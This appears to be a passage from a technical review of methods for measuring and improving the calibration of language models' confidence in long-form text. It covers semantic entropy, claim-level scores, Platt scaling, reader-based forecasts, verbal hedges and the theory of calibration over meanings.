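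The test used biographies that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. The researchers labelled the 150 factoids by hand and found 45 of them false. Semantic entropy separated true from false factoids better than two alternatives. The first asked GPT-4 whether the factoid was likely to be true, and the second showed it the newly generated answers before asking. When the researchers discarded the most uncertain factoids, semantic entropy also gave the highest accuracy among the rest until 20% had been discarded, after which the second alternative was narrowly ahead.

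This is good evidence that the model's own variation carries information about individual claims in a long text. But the test included only 45 errors, and it suited the method because one would expect a model to make things up about little-known people. The experiment also measured ranking without testing calibration. Entropy isn't a probability, so a reader can't tell from a value of 0.56 how likely the claim is to be true.

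Oddly, a claim also gets the same uncertainty score whether it wins or loses the vote three to one. If all three new answers say 1951, the groups are again 3/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is again 0.56.

The method takes a lot of compute for long text. For short answers, it takes roughly ten times as much as a plain answer, according to OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford research group behind the method. A page with thirty factoids would need 540 extra answers. The researchers say the main source of errors is how the questions are written, because they sometimes miss the point of the factoid.

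### A comparison on newer models

Bouchard and colleagues compared most of these methods on five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, with ten extra drafts for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

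Counting support was again the best option, in a slightly refined form. A small model estimates the probability that each draft implies the claim, and the confidence is the average of these probabilities. Its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.79 on biographies and between 0.67 and 0.72 on the science and geography prompts. Some methods that score each claim by its position in a network of claims and drafts did better on biographies, but by at most 0.01, and they needed about three times as many comparisons. Five extra drafts worked nearly as well as ten.

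Semantic entropy did much worse than in the original experiment, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.63 on biographies and 0.54 to 0.57 on the other prompts. Bouchard and colleagues attribute this to how small the claims were. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", a natural question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer and presenter. The model can give a different correct answer each time, and the method counts this variation as uncertainty. A question that allows only one answer, such as whether she was an actor, reveals the answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger factoids, which are easier to turn into questions. They also wrote six questions for each factoid, while Bouchard and colleagues wrote one, so the size of the claims may not be the whole explanation.

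Calibration was no better than on the older open models. The support score had an ECE between 0.10 and 0.15 on biographies and between 0.14 and 0.17 on the other prompts. When models were asked to state their confidence in each claim, the ECE ranged from 0.06 (Llama 4 on science and geography) to 0.28 (Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same prompts), and the stated confidence ranked claims less well than the support score throughout.

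A method can rank claims fairly well and still be badly calibrated. PageRank, one of the network methods, had an AUROC of 0.77 and an ECE of 0.71 on the biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash. It divides a total of 1 among all the claims and drafts in the network, so every claim gets a score close to zero, and the calibration error is close to the model's accuracy of 0.72. These scores don't work as probabilities, but they are a decent guide to which claims to check first.

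A score that only ranks claims can still improve a text. When the researchers discarded the lower-scoring half of the claims in those biographies, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. They warn that the shorter text also sounds more confident and that readers can no longer see where the doubts were.

These studies pool claims about famous and obscure people, so it is less clear how much of the ranking comes from telling one claim from another. Amit and colleagues found weaker results for small units on SALT, their benchmark of tasks with one correct output. For many models, the AUROC for atomic units was between 0.45 and 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Ranking was clearly better for whole lines of output, while calibration differed less between lines and atomic units. These tasks are unlike biographies, so the results don't refute the higher figures, but they are a reason not to read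 an AUROC of 0.8 as the chance of spotting the one false claim in a paragraph.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If a score ranks claims well but its values are wrong, the obvious remedy is to relabel the values. For example, if a check of a large sample shows that claims with a score of 0.9 are true 60% of the time, 0.9 is replaced with 0.6. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* left this step out to compare the raw scores.

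The step makes a large difference. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had two models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, write biographies of 8,541 people who appear in real Google queries. Liu and Wu scored each claim by how often it recurred in other drafts. For Llama 2, the average squared gap between score and accuracy was 0.323, or a typical gap of 57 percentage points. Taken as probabilities, the raw scores had a Brier score of 0.463, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by assigning 0.5 to every claim.

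The researchers then fitted a simple correction, known as Platt scaling, to the claims about 80% of the people and tested it on the rest. It passes the score s through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable constants:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs)).

The average squared gap fell from 0.323 to 0.00022, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 1.5 percentage points, and the Brier score fell to 0.196. If b is positive, the curve keeps claims in the same order, so the improvement came entirely from correcting the scale of the scores, not from a better ability to tell true claims from false ones.

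An average over thousands of people can hide large errors about some of them, so Liu and Wu also measured calibration within 77 overlapping groups. They based the groups on nationality, gender, the amount of data about the person in Wikidata (a public database), whether the person plays professional sports, whether the person has a film-database entry, and pairs of these. After Platt scaling, the worst group's squared gap was still 0.058, which corresponds to a gap of about 24 percentage points. They then added a constant for each group to the formula, so that the same score could give different probabilities for, for example, a well-documented athlete and an obscure politician. This cut the worst group's gap to about 8 points. It also lowered the overall Brier score to 0.181, because group membership helps predict accuracy even when the score is known.

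This is the strongest result in favour of claim-level calibration, but the fit used nearly 300,000 labelled claims, and its guarantee covers only biographies of the kind it was fitted on, in groups specified in advance. The labels came from a language model with access to Wikipedia, so the scores are calibrated to that model's verdicts.

It is hard to tell from the existing tests whether a correction carries over to other subjects. Bouchard and colleagues chose a cut-off score on the science and geography prompts, then accepted every claim in Llama 4's biographies that scored above it. This gave an F1, which combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims accepted, of 0.812, compared with 0.840 for a cut-off chosen on biographies. They describe this as good transfer. But about 69% of the claims in those biographies were true, so the borrowed cut-off did no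 better than accepting every claim, which would have scored about 0.81.

Liu and Wu also tried to guarantee the accuracy of a whole biography. They removed all claims that scored below a threshold, chosen so that the remaining claims would all be true with a given probability, from 50% to 90%. This technique, called conformal prediction, met the target on average over all people. It missed the target within individual groups, though by less when the threshold could vary by group.

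*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, by Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), brings together the steps described so far. The method splits a response into claims, combines a score for agreement between drafts with a score from the model itself, and uses labelled data to correct the result. The final score is meant to help someone decide whether to accept a claim, look it up or pass it to an expert. The tests used short questions, so they don't show how the method performs on a full page of text.

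On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the method's ECE for GPT-4o was 0.006, the lowest of any method tested on that model. But its AUROC was only 0.62 and its Brier score was 0.208. The probability of GPT-4o's plain answers had a worse ECE (0.090) but a better AUROC (0.77) and Brier score (0.163). The comparison is rough because one method scores claims and the other scores answers, but a person deciding what to look up would probably prefer the answer probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, Platt scaling reached an ECE of 0.013 with an AUROC of 0.495, so its scores were well calibrated but about as good as chance at telling right from wrong.

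### A distribution for the whole answer

A list of claim confidences doesn't show whether the errors are likely to occur together. Suppose two pages each have thirty claims with a confidence of 0.5. On one page, the model is unsure which of two people with the same name the user meant, so the claims are all true or all false. On the other, the claims are independent, so about half will be true. The lists are identical, but a reader who knew this would treat the pages very differently.

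Huang and colleagues describe the correctness of a whole answer with a probability distribution. They point out that a confidence of 80% in a long answer is ambiguous, since it could mean an 80% chance that the answer is entirely right or certainty that it is 80% right. They therefore have the model assign a probability to each level of correctness. It might give a 10% chance that the answer is 60% right, a 60% chance that it is 80% right, and a 30% chance that it is fully right. The page about the ambiguous name would have half of its probability at 0% and half at 100%, and the other page would have nearly all of it around 50%.

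To score this, they compute an ordinary ECE for each level of correctness and average the results:

ECE-M = Σ Pr(correctness = s) × ECE(s), summed over the levels s.

They get the distribution either by having the model grade its own answer several times, on a scale such as 0 to 5, or by measuring how similar the answer is to other drafts. In both cases, the results form the distribution.

Across five models from 2023 and 2024, comparing drafts gave an average ECE-M of 18.3% on ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers. The correlation between expected and actual correctness was 0.47. On summaries of news articles, the same method had an ECE-M of 64.5%, compared with 15.2% for self-grading. Two good summaries of the same article can differ a lot, which may be why disagreement between drafts was a poor sign of error there.

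These errors are too large for the distributions to be very useful yet. For most of the tasks, GPT-4 graded each answer as a whole, and such grades can reflect relevance and coherence as well as factual accuracy. The approach also can't identify which sentence a reader should check. But it shows that dependence between claims can be part of a well-defined target, which answers one objection to long-form calibration. A system could usefully report both a distribution for the page and a confidence for each claim.

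### Errors that every draft repeats

Most of the successful scores measure agreement between a model's samples, which can all contain the same error. When the semantic entropy paper came out, Farquhar said in a University of Oxford press release (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." A model that has learned a false claim from its training data will repeat it in every draft. Chauhan notes that one biography could contain both a common misconception that the model always repeats and an obscure date that it invents anew each time. Sampling would flag the date but give the misconception a high score.

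Abbasli and colleagues tested this with TruthfulQA, whose questions draw on popular misconceptions. For GPT-4o, their method's ECE rose from 0.006 on trivia to 0.412 on TruthfulQA. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the questions, because the trivia result used only agreement between drafts and the TruthfulQA result used only GPT-4o's stated confidence. But ECE also rose for smaller models whose scores relied mostly or entirely on agreement in both tests, from 0.200 to 0.506 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.126 to 0.419 for Qwen2.5 7B. A method in which one model questions another to find contradictions had an ECE of only 0.112 for GPT-4o, though it did far worse for some of the smaller models.

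Errors repeated across drafts limit how well claims can be ranked, but they don't rule out calibration. Suppose 100 claims appear in all ten drafts and eight of them are misconceptions. A correction based on labelled data would lower their confidence from 1 to 0.92, which is right for the group, although the eight false claims would still get the same score as the 92 true ones. But on a subject where half of the claims the model always repeats are misconceptions, 0.92 is far too high, and no one could tell from the drafts. Abbasli and colleagues recommend outside evidence or active cross-examination for such questions.

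## The reply that a reader's forecasts can be calibrated

Claim-level scores aren't part of the text, so someone who reads the chemist's biography learns only what the prose conveys, not the 0.4 or 0.8 that a researcher computed for the year 1949. Band and colleagues start from this reader and argue that nobody needs to score the text. Instead, people read it, later face a question it bears on, and forecast the answer. A forecast is a set of probabilities, so the formulas for short answers apply to it directly.

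Their example is a doctor who reads a case note from a language model and then has to choose a treatment. The note may make forty statements in any order and wording, but the doctor needs to know which condition the patient has. Once she puts 20% on condition A and 80% on condition B, it doesn't matter how anyone would split the note into claims.

### The reader function

A user gives the model an open-ended prompt, and the model writes a text z. Later the user meets a question x, which has a correct answer y. The reader function f takes the question and the text and returns a forecast, f(x, z), which spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible answers. The model is calibrated with respect to that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. In the weakest version of the definition, this means

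Pr(top answer is correct | probability on top answer = β) = β, for every β from 0 to 1.

This is Guo and colleagues' formula for classifiers, with a reader in place of the network. The strictest version covers the whole forecast, so among all the cases where the doctor says 20% A and 80% B, 20% of the patients must have A and 80% must have B.

This definition makes calibration a property of the model, the reader and the set of questions together, and even a bad model can satisfy it. Suppose a third of patients with certain symptoms have condition A and the rest have B. A doctor who ignores the model's notes and always gives A a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated, so every model is calibrated with respect to her, including one that writes nonsense.

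The training objective is more demanding. It is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer:

score = log f(x, z)_y.

The score is 0 when the reader assigns probability 1 to the correct answer, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches 0. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, and it also rewards text that helps the reader tell the answers apart. The doctor who ignores her notes averages −0.64 whatever the model writes, and she would do better only with a note she could learn from.

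Proper scores all have the same optimum in theory, but the choice between them can matter in training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five of them as rewards for GPT-OSS-120b, an open OpenAI model, on yes-or-no questions about news events. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score and ranking, while training on the log score gave the lowest ECE.

Calibrated forecasts also help the reader decide when to act. Suppose she loses 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.3 points for saying "I don't know". Building on earlier work in decision theory, Band and colleagues prove that if her confidence in her top answers is calibrated, she can answer whenever it is above 0.7, and no other threshold would give her a lower average loss. She can also calculate that loss before she learns any of the answers.

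### A paragraph about a barrel of apples

In one prompt, Band and colleagues asked about a classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on a ship. The trained model gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and some other book 5%. A reader with no other information would use these figures as her forecast of which book it is. The answer is *Treasure Island*, so her score is log 0.75, or −0.29. If it had been *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, her score would have been log 0.15, or −1.90.

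Overstating its confidence would lower the model's average score. If the four percentages are right given the model's information, stating them scores −0.80 on average. Claiming 97% for *Treasure Island* and 1% for each alternative would score −0.03 when *Treasure Island* is right and −4.61 when it isn't, for an average of −1.17.

Another prompt asked which GTPases (enzymes that work as molecular switches) amino acids need in order to activate mTORC1, a protein complex that controls cell growth. The model put 70% on mTORC1 itself, 20% on Rheb and 10% on the correct answer, the Rag GTPases. Its score is log 0.10, or −2.30. That is poor, but the researchers' comparison model, trained only to be accurate, named a wrong type of GTPase without hedging. A reader who believed it would give the correct answer no chance, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In training, the researchers replace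 zero with 0.0001, which scores −9.21.

### Teaching a model to write for the reader

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. They took questions from TriviaQA and had another language model turn each one into a prompt asking for a paragraph, as in the barrel example.

In the first step, which the researchers call summary distillation, the model learns to express doubt. Llama 2 wrote eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 prompts. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, then merged each set of eight into one summary that stated a confidence in each claim based on how often it occurred. If six of the eight drafts named *Treasure Island*, the summary might give it a 75% chance. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 to write such a summary directly from the prompt. The claim-level methods also count drafts, but here the resulting confidence is written into the text itself.

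*SelfReflect* (2025) gives a reason to start from samples. It measures how faithfully a summary describes the range of answers a model would give. Current models couldn't write a faithful summary by reasoning about their uncertainty, even after explicit fine-tuning, but they could when the prompt included a set of their own answers. The fine-tuning result doesn't contradict summary distillation outright, because *SelfReflect* compares the summary with the model's own spread of answers, whereas a reader's forecasts have to match the truth.

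The second step is reinforcement learning on another 40,000 prompts, with the log score as the reward. Every paragraph the model tries out needs a forecast, which is too many forecasts for human readers to make and expensive with Claude. The researchers therefore trained a surrogate reader to imitate Claude's forecasts. One small model lists the possible answers that the paragraph mentions, and another gives each a probability.

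The surrogate rates answers one at a time, so its probabilities need not add up to 1. A paragraph that made every candidate look certain would then get a perfect log score. To prevent this, the researchers subtract five times the distance between the total and 1 from the reward. Two candidates at 0.9 each add up to 1.8 and lose 4 points, while the gain over a calibrated 0.5 each is only 0.59. The researchers prove that the reward stays strictly proper with any multiplier above 1. A further penalty keeps the model's writing close to what it learned from the summaries, which leaves it less room to exploit the surrogate's mistakes.

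### What the trained model achieved

The main tests used held-out questions from TriviaQA and three datasets the model had not trained on: Jeopardy (questions from the quiz show), SciQ (science exam questions) and BioASQ (biomedical questions written by experts). Claude acted as the reader, and people repeated the TriviaQA test. The 500 biographies had no questions, so Claude split each text into claims, checked them against Wikipedia, and identified how much confidence the text expressed in each.

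| Test | Trained for accuracy only: accuracy, ECE | After summaries: accuracy, ECE | After both steps: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Claude as reader | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
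| Biographies, by claim | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The model trained only for accuracy is a weak baseline for calibration. It doesn't hedge, so the automated tests give all its answers a confidence of 1, and its ECE equals its error rate. Almost any hedging would lower the ECE, even giving every trivia answer the same 65% confidence. Band and colleagues raise this worry, and their reliability diagrams show that the confidences of the model trained for calibration cover a wide range and follow accuracy fairly closely on TriviaQA. But their tables don't report Brier scores or AUROC, so it is hard to tell how well the stated confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

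Comparing the two training steps is more informative, since both versions hedge. Reinforcement learning cut the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.166 to 0.108 and raised accuracy by almost four points. This is slightly better than the 0.112 from writing eight drafts per test prompt and having Claude summarize them, and it takes only one draft. GPT-4, with eight example summaries in its prompt, had an ECE of 0.119 and was right 80.4% of the time. A small model with much less knowledge was therefore about as well calibrated on trivia as the strongest OpenAI model of the time.

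Calibration is worse on unfamiliar material, with the ECE doubling on SciQ and tripling on BioASQ. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every level. The sums for the four question sets are 76%, 75%, 78% and 73%. So if the model was overconfident at every level, it sounded about equally sure on trivia, where it was right 65% of the time, and on biomedical questions, where it was right 39% of the time. It would have learned how confident to sound about trivia and then sounded just as confident in a field it knew much less about.

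The biographies come closest here to testing a whole page, and their ECE of 0.266 improves on 0.601 but is still large. GPT-4 did better, at 0.210, when only asked to indicate its uncertainty with probabilities. The model trained for calibration was also several points more accurate than the model trained for accuracy. Band and colleagues attribute this to a larger share of less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

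### It depends on the questions

Scoring a reader's forecasts has an advantage over scoring the claims on the page because someone other than the model chooses the questions. A model can't improve its score by filling a paragraph with safe facts if the question is about something else. In the tests that used questions, a paragraph that offered no plausible answer counted as a wrong answer given with full confidence. The question also determines how precise the answer must be.

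But the result then depends on which questions the reader asks. Suppose a model attaches 70% confidence to everything it writes about politicians, and gets 90% of their offices and 50% of their dates right. A reader who asks equal numbers of questions about each will find it perfectly calibrated. A historian who asks only about dates will find it overconfident by 20 percentage points. Both apply the definition correctly. A claim-level score has the same weakness, as Liu and Wu's groups of people showed, but the claims it scores are at least written in the text.

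The experiments also made the questions unusually easy to anticipate, because each prompt came from the question that would later test the response. The model was in effect writing a long answer to a trivia question, and only the part that answered it was scored. In the *Treasure Island* example, the model also wrote that it was "confident the boy's adventures involve searching for buried treasure", and no question checked that. Real users ask for a page about a topic and may need any part of it. Band and colleagues suggest building a more representative set of questions, which would help, but someone would still have to decide what the set should represent.

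### It depends on the reader

Band and colleagues told both Claude, the simulated reader, and the human readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer when making forecasts. They also asked the human readers to take the paragraphs literally. They sent a trial item to 117 crowdworkers, gave a longer test to the 32 who passed, and kept the best 15. Later they dropped five whose answers had come to disagree with Claude's. The human results in the table therefore come from careful, literal readers, chosen partly because their answers agreed with Claude's.

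Even so, people and Claude often read different confidences from the same paragraph. For the final model, the correlation between two people's readings was 0.89, but between a person's and Claude's it was only 0.63. The ECE was nearly the same for both kinds of reader (0.116 and 0.108), so readers can get similar calibration scores while making quite different forecasts from the same text.

The paragraph about GTPases shows how this can happen. After giving the Rag GTPases only a 10% chance, the model wrote that it believed amino acids bind to Rag GTPases, which then activate mTORC1. A reader who extracts the percentages will stay at 10%, but one who thinks about what the later sentence implies may well conclude that the Rag GTPases are the most likely answer. If the surrogate reader mostly looked for a list of percentages, it had little reason to penalize this contradiction.

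Some evidence suggests that ordinary readers don't behave like the simulated ones. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reviews research in which users systematically overestimated how accurate language models' answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident whether or not the answers were right. A text that produces calibrated forecasts in a literal reader could therefore produce overconfident ones in most of its users. Language models are also biased as readers. In experiments the paper describes, they took a speaker's "likely" to mean a higher probability when they themselves believed the statement, which people also do, but much less.

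Differences among readers are not enough reason to reject the approach. A weather service's readers differ too, and its forecasts are still worth calibrating. But anyone who claims that a model is calibrated in this sense has to specify the reader, and a test with a simulated reader supports the claim only to the extent that real users read the same way.

### What "likely" means to the reader

Most expressions of doubt in the trained model's answers were percentages, which leave little to interpret. Its biographies had more phrases such as "I believe" and "I am certain". To score these, Band and colleagues gave Claude a table of probabilities for ten expressions, taken from a 1990 study of human readers. The table gives 0.3 for "possible", 0.75 for "likely" and 0.95 for "almost certain", and Claude could extend it to other phrases. Part of the ECE of 0.266 therefore depends on the probabilities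 assigned to these phrases.

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign probabilities to eleven expressions of likelihood, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated the others somewhat higher than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%.

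Few readers take "possible" to mean the average of 37%, because one group takes it to mean something close to zero and another nearly 50%. The word can't be calibrated for both groups, whichever claims a writer applies it to. Opposites cause a similar but smaller problem, because people's average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%. A reader may therefore draw different conclusions from "likely to be true" and "unlikely to be false".

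One response is to set the value of each hedge from the model's own accuracy. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) first collected human ratings of the confidence conveyed by 115 expressions, with an average of several hundred ratings per expression. They used these ratings to score the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 on four question sets. The hedges ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance in seven of the eight cases, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. They then learned a new value for each expression from how often the model was right when using it, pulling similar expressions towards similar values so that rare ones didn't get erratic values. With the new values, hedges from a single answer worked about as well as methods that need several sampled answers.

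This makes the words informative to readers who know the fitted values, but it doesn't help a user who reads "very likely" in the ordinary sense. The fitted values also may not hold in another field, as Liu and Cohan found when they moved hedges from one dataset to another. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) instead uses people's ordinary reading of hedges, drawing on a large set of hedged statements and human judgments of how confident they sound. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on these judgments improved both its calibration and its separation of right answers from wrong ones on several question sets.

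### Scoring prose that people wrote

Researchers faced this problem in human writing before language models. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) examined 14 documents about international politics, including two declassified US National Intelligence Estimates. The documents contained expressions such as "a fair chance" and predictions as vague as Iran "backing down". Lehner and colleagues extracted 237 predicted events and asked at least three experienced readers what probability the document gave to each one. Other people, who hadn't seen the documents, judged whether the events had happened.

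This is the reader function with human readers, and it worked reasonably well. The three readers who covered every document had an agreement score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect, though one inferred an average probability of 71% and another 62%. They disagreed widely on some sentences, such as a statement that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in Iraq, from which they inferred chances of 70%, 50% and 30% that it would do so. For the 187 events with a settled outcome, the average inferred probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points, similar to the error in studies where political experts stated numbers directly.

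The average error for single events was much worse, at 0.36, when saying 50% every time would give 0.50. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to the choice of events. The documents' authors left out obvious predictions and mostly described things they expected to happen, so 61% of the inferred probabilities lay between 0.7 and 0.9. Lehner and colleagues see no way for this selection to produce good calibration artificially. That seems too generous, because an author can avoid writing about subjects on which they are overconfident. To compare documents, they suggest giving the readers of every document the same well-defined questions, as Band and colleagues later did with trivia.

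The strongest human results come from writers who had agreed on a scale. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from about six years of reports by a Canadian intelligence unit. The analysts assigned numbers to their words, such as 1/10 for "very unlikely" and 9/10 for "almost certain". Their forecasts had an AUROC of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.074. Always giving the overall share of events that occurred would have scored 0.24 on the Brier measure. The typical gap between forecast and outcome was 12.7 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were underconfident. Moving each forecast to a more extreme point on their scale, such as from 0.75 to 0.9, cut the gap to 4.6 points.

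Mandel and Barnes could not score every forecast. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts described events too loosely to tell clearly whether they had happened. About another 16% of the forecasts had no number because the analysts had written "could" or "might", which Mandel and Barnes considered too imprecise to translate. The results changed little when the researchers put the excluded cases back with neutral values. For example, counting "could" and "might" as 50% gave a Brier score of 0.097.

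Tetlock and Mellers (2014) objected in *Judging political judgment* that the study of these analysts might not be comparable with Tetlock's earlier research, in which experts had done far worse. The analysts may have had easier questions, but a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no sign that this explained their success. It took 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports, of which 2,013 used verbal probabilities that the researchers could translate into numbers. Those 2,013 forecasts were again well calibrated and somewhat underconfident.

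So prose can be calibrated when writers and readers share a scale and the events are clear enough to check. But even among professionals writing for policymakers, 44% of the forecasts could not be coded. A language model could follow such a scale more consistently than a team of analysts, but it would also need to use "could" less often.

### A measure of usefulness in place of a reader

Ulmer and colleagues ask whether verbal expressions of uncertainty need exact calibration, and suggest looking at what results when a listener acts on them. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, take a related approach from Bayesian decision theory. They assume a user can rate how good a response would be if some other response were the correct one. This rating is a similarity measure, S, which serves as the user's utility, and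 they derive a response's uncertainty from it.

Suppose S runs from 0 to 1. A model writes a response and then ten more to the same prompt, and the first response has an average similarity of 0.8 to the others. If the model's samples are a fair picture of what the correct response might be, the user should expect a utility of 0.8. To check this, a researcher compares responses with reference answers. The model is calibrated if responses with an expected utility of 0.8 really achieve 0.8 on average, and likewise at other levels. The gap, averaged over all prompts, is a general form of the ECE:

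generalized ECE = average of |expected utility − average utility achieved at that level|.

If S is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, this is the ordinary ECE. Other choices of S can give credit for partly correct answers, so no one has to call a whole response true or false, and can ignore differences that don't matter to the user. Wang and Holmes describe a model that is certain of an answer but supports it with different facts each time. Grouping its responses by whether they imply one another would make it look very uncertain, while a utility that scores only the answer would not. They consider their framework more general than Band and colleagues' because a utility can be based on a reader's forecast.

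In their experiments, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 models answered questions from five datasets. Expected utility was generally better calibrated than P(True) or verbalized confidence, except on TruthfulQA, where a misconception can make all the samples agree. The models had to answer in a single line, so these results are weak evidence about page-length text. A separate test on translation into Kurdish and Tamil used character overlap as the utility, and the error was 0.083 for GPT-4o and 0.303 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

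For a page of text, the hard part is choosing S. Someone has to decide how much a wrong birth year should count against a missing job, and two users may reasonably disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026), which uses expected utility to choose what a model should write when a request is ambiguous, leaves this decision to whoever builds the system. That is sensible for a tutoring program with a known purpose. But a general assistant rarely has information about what its reader will do with the page, and the reader can't use an expected utility of 0.8 that stays inside the system to work out which sentence to doubt.

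## Whether the many wordings of one claim prevent calibration

The argument from free text used a model that spreads a probability of 0.8 over 200 wordings of a true claim and puts the other 0.2 on one wording of a false claim. Nobody can list every sentence that states the true claim, but a researcher can estimate its probability by sampling. Of 50 answers drawn from this model, about 40 will state the true claim, mostly in different words, and about 10 will state the false one. Counting the answers by meaning gives a confidence of about 0.8, with a typical sampling error of six percentage points.

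We can therefore measure a model's confidence in a short answer even when the answer can be worded in many ways. That confidence may still be miscalibrated. For example, a model could give the same answer 80% of the time on questions where that answer is right only half the time. Nakkiran and colleagues tested how often such mismatches occur and proposed a theory of when they shouldn't.

### Collapsing many strings into one meaning

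They use a collapsing function, B, which maps each answer to one of a limited set of meanings. For factual questions, a language model extracts a short answer from each text and then judges which short answers are equivalent. The probability of a meaning is the total over its wordings:

Pr(meaning k) = sum of Pr(text) over all texts that B maps to k.

This makes the language model a classifier, like the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. Its prediction is the most probable meaning, and its confidence is that meaning's probability.

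Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.45, "It's Paris" 0.30, "The capital of France is Paris" 0.15 and "Rome" 0.10. No single string gets more than 0.45, but the three that mean Paris add up to 0.90. A researcher who samples 50 answers might find that 45 of them mean Paris, which also gives 0.90. To test calibration, the researcher collects all the questions on which the top meaning gets about 0.90 and checks whether that meaning is correct on 90% of them.

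A model can be calibrated for one choice of B and not for another. Grouping answers is easy when they name a capital city and harder when they are vaguer. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, point out that judgments of equivalence need not be transitive. A judge might match "1949" with "about 1950", and "about 1950" with "1951", but not "1949" with "1951". Their procedure compares each new answer with the first member of each group, so the order of the answers can change the groups.

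### Why predicting text might calibrate meanings

A base model is one trained only to predict text. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to human-written text, and has no term for meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this training can still produce calibration over meanings.

1. **Calibration means that no easy improvement is left (proved).** Suppose the model's top meaning gets 0.7 on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every string with that meaning by 6/7, and of every other string by 4/3, changes the 0.7 to 0.6. The average loss on these questions falls by 0.6 log(6/7) + 0.4 log(4/3), or about 0.023. The theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated on its top meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on the confidence, would lower the loss. It holds for any B, however many wordings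 a meaning has.

2. **Training removes improvements that are easy to learn (assumed).** This is weaker than assuming that training finds the best possible model. There is a proof of a related result for neural networks, but not of the assumption itself.

3. **The adjustment is easy if the model can predict its own answer (partly proved).** A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris less likely it has to change the probabilities from the first token on. Let g be the chance that the finished answer will have the top meaning if the model writes a given token next. The token's new probability is proportional to its old probability × (1 + cg), where c is about −0.36 in the example above. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make this change if it has access to g. That a model would learn to do so in training is a conjecture.

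Together, the steps imply that a base model should be calibrated over meanings if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed, even if it doesn't know which answer is right.

The argument also depends on the test questions resembling the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, because human-written text often repeats the misconceptions those questions cover.

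### Short answers, long reasoning and post-training

They ran more than 650 tests on open models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question. Two datasets contained mathematics problems and two contained factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, by chain of thought (writing out the reasoning before the answer).

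Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Size made little difference, even among models with a billion parameters or fewer. Smaller models get more questions wrong, but their answers also vary more. The models were as well calibrated in full sentences as in single phrases, which is the most direct evidence against the premise that wording prevents calibration.

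Chain of thought made base models underconfident on mathematics. The theory allows this miscalibration because a model can't easily predict the result of a calculation before doing it. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 all go wrong in different ways, the confidence in the most common answer is only 0.6. But on school mathematics, the most common answer was right for almost every problem.

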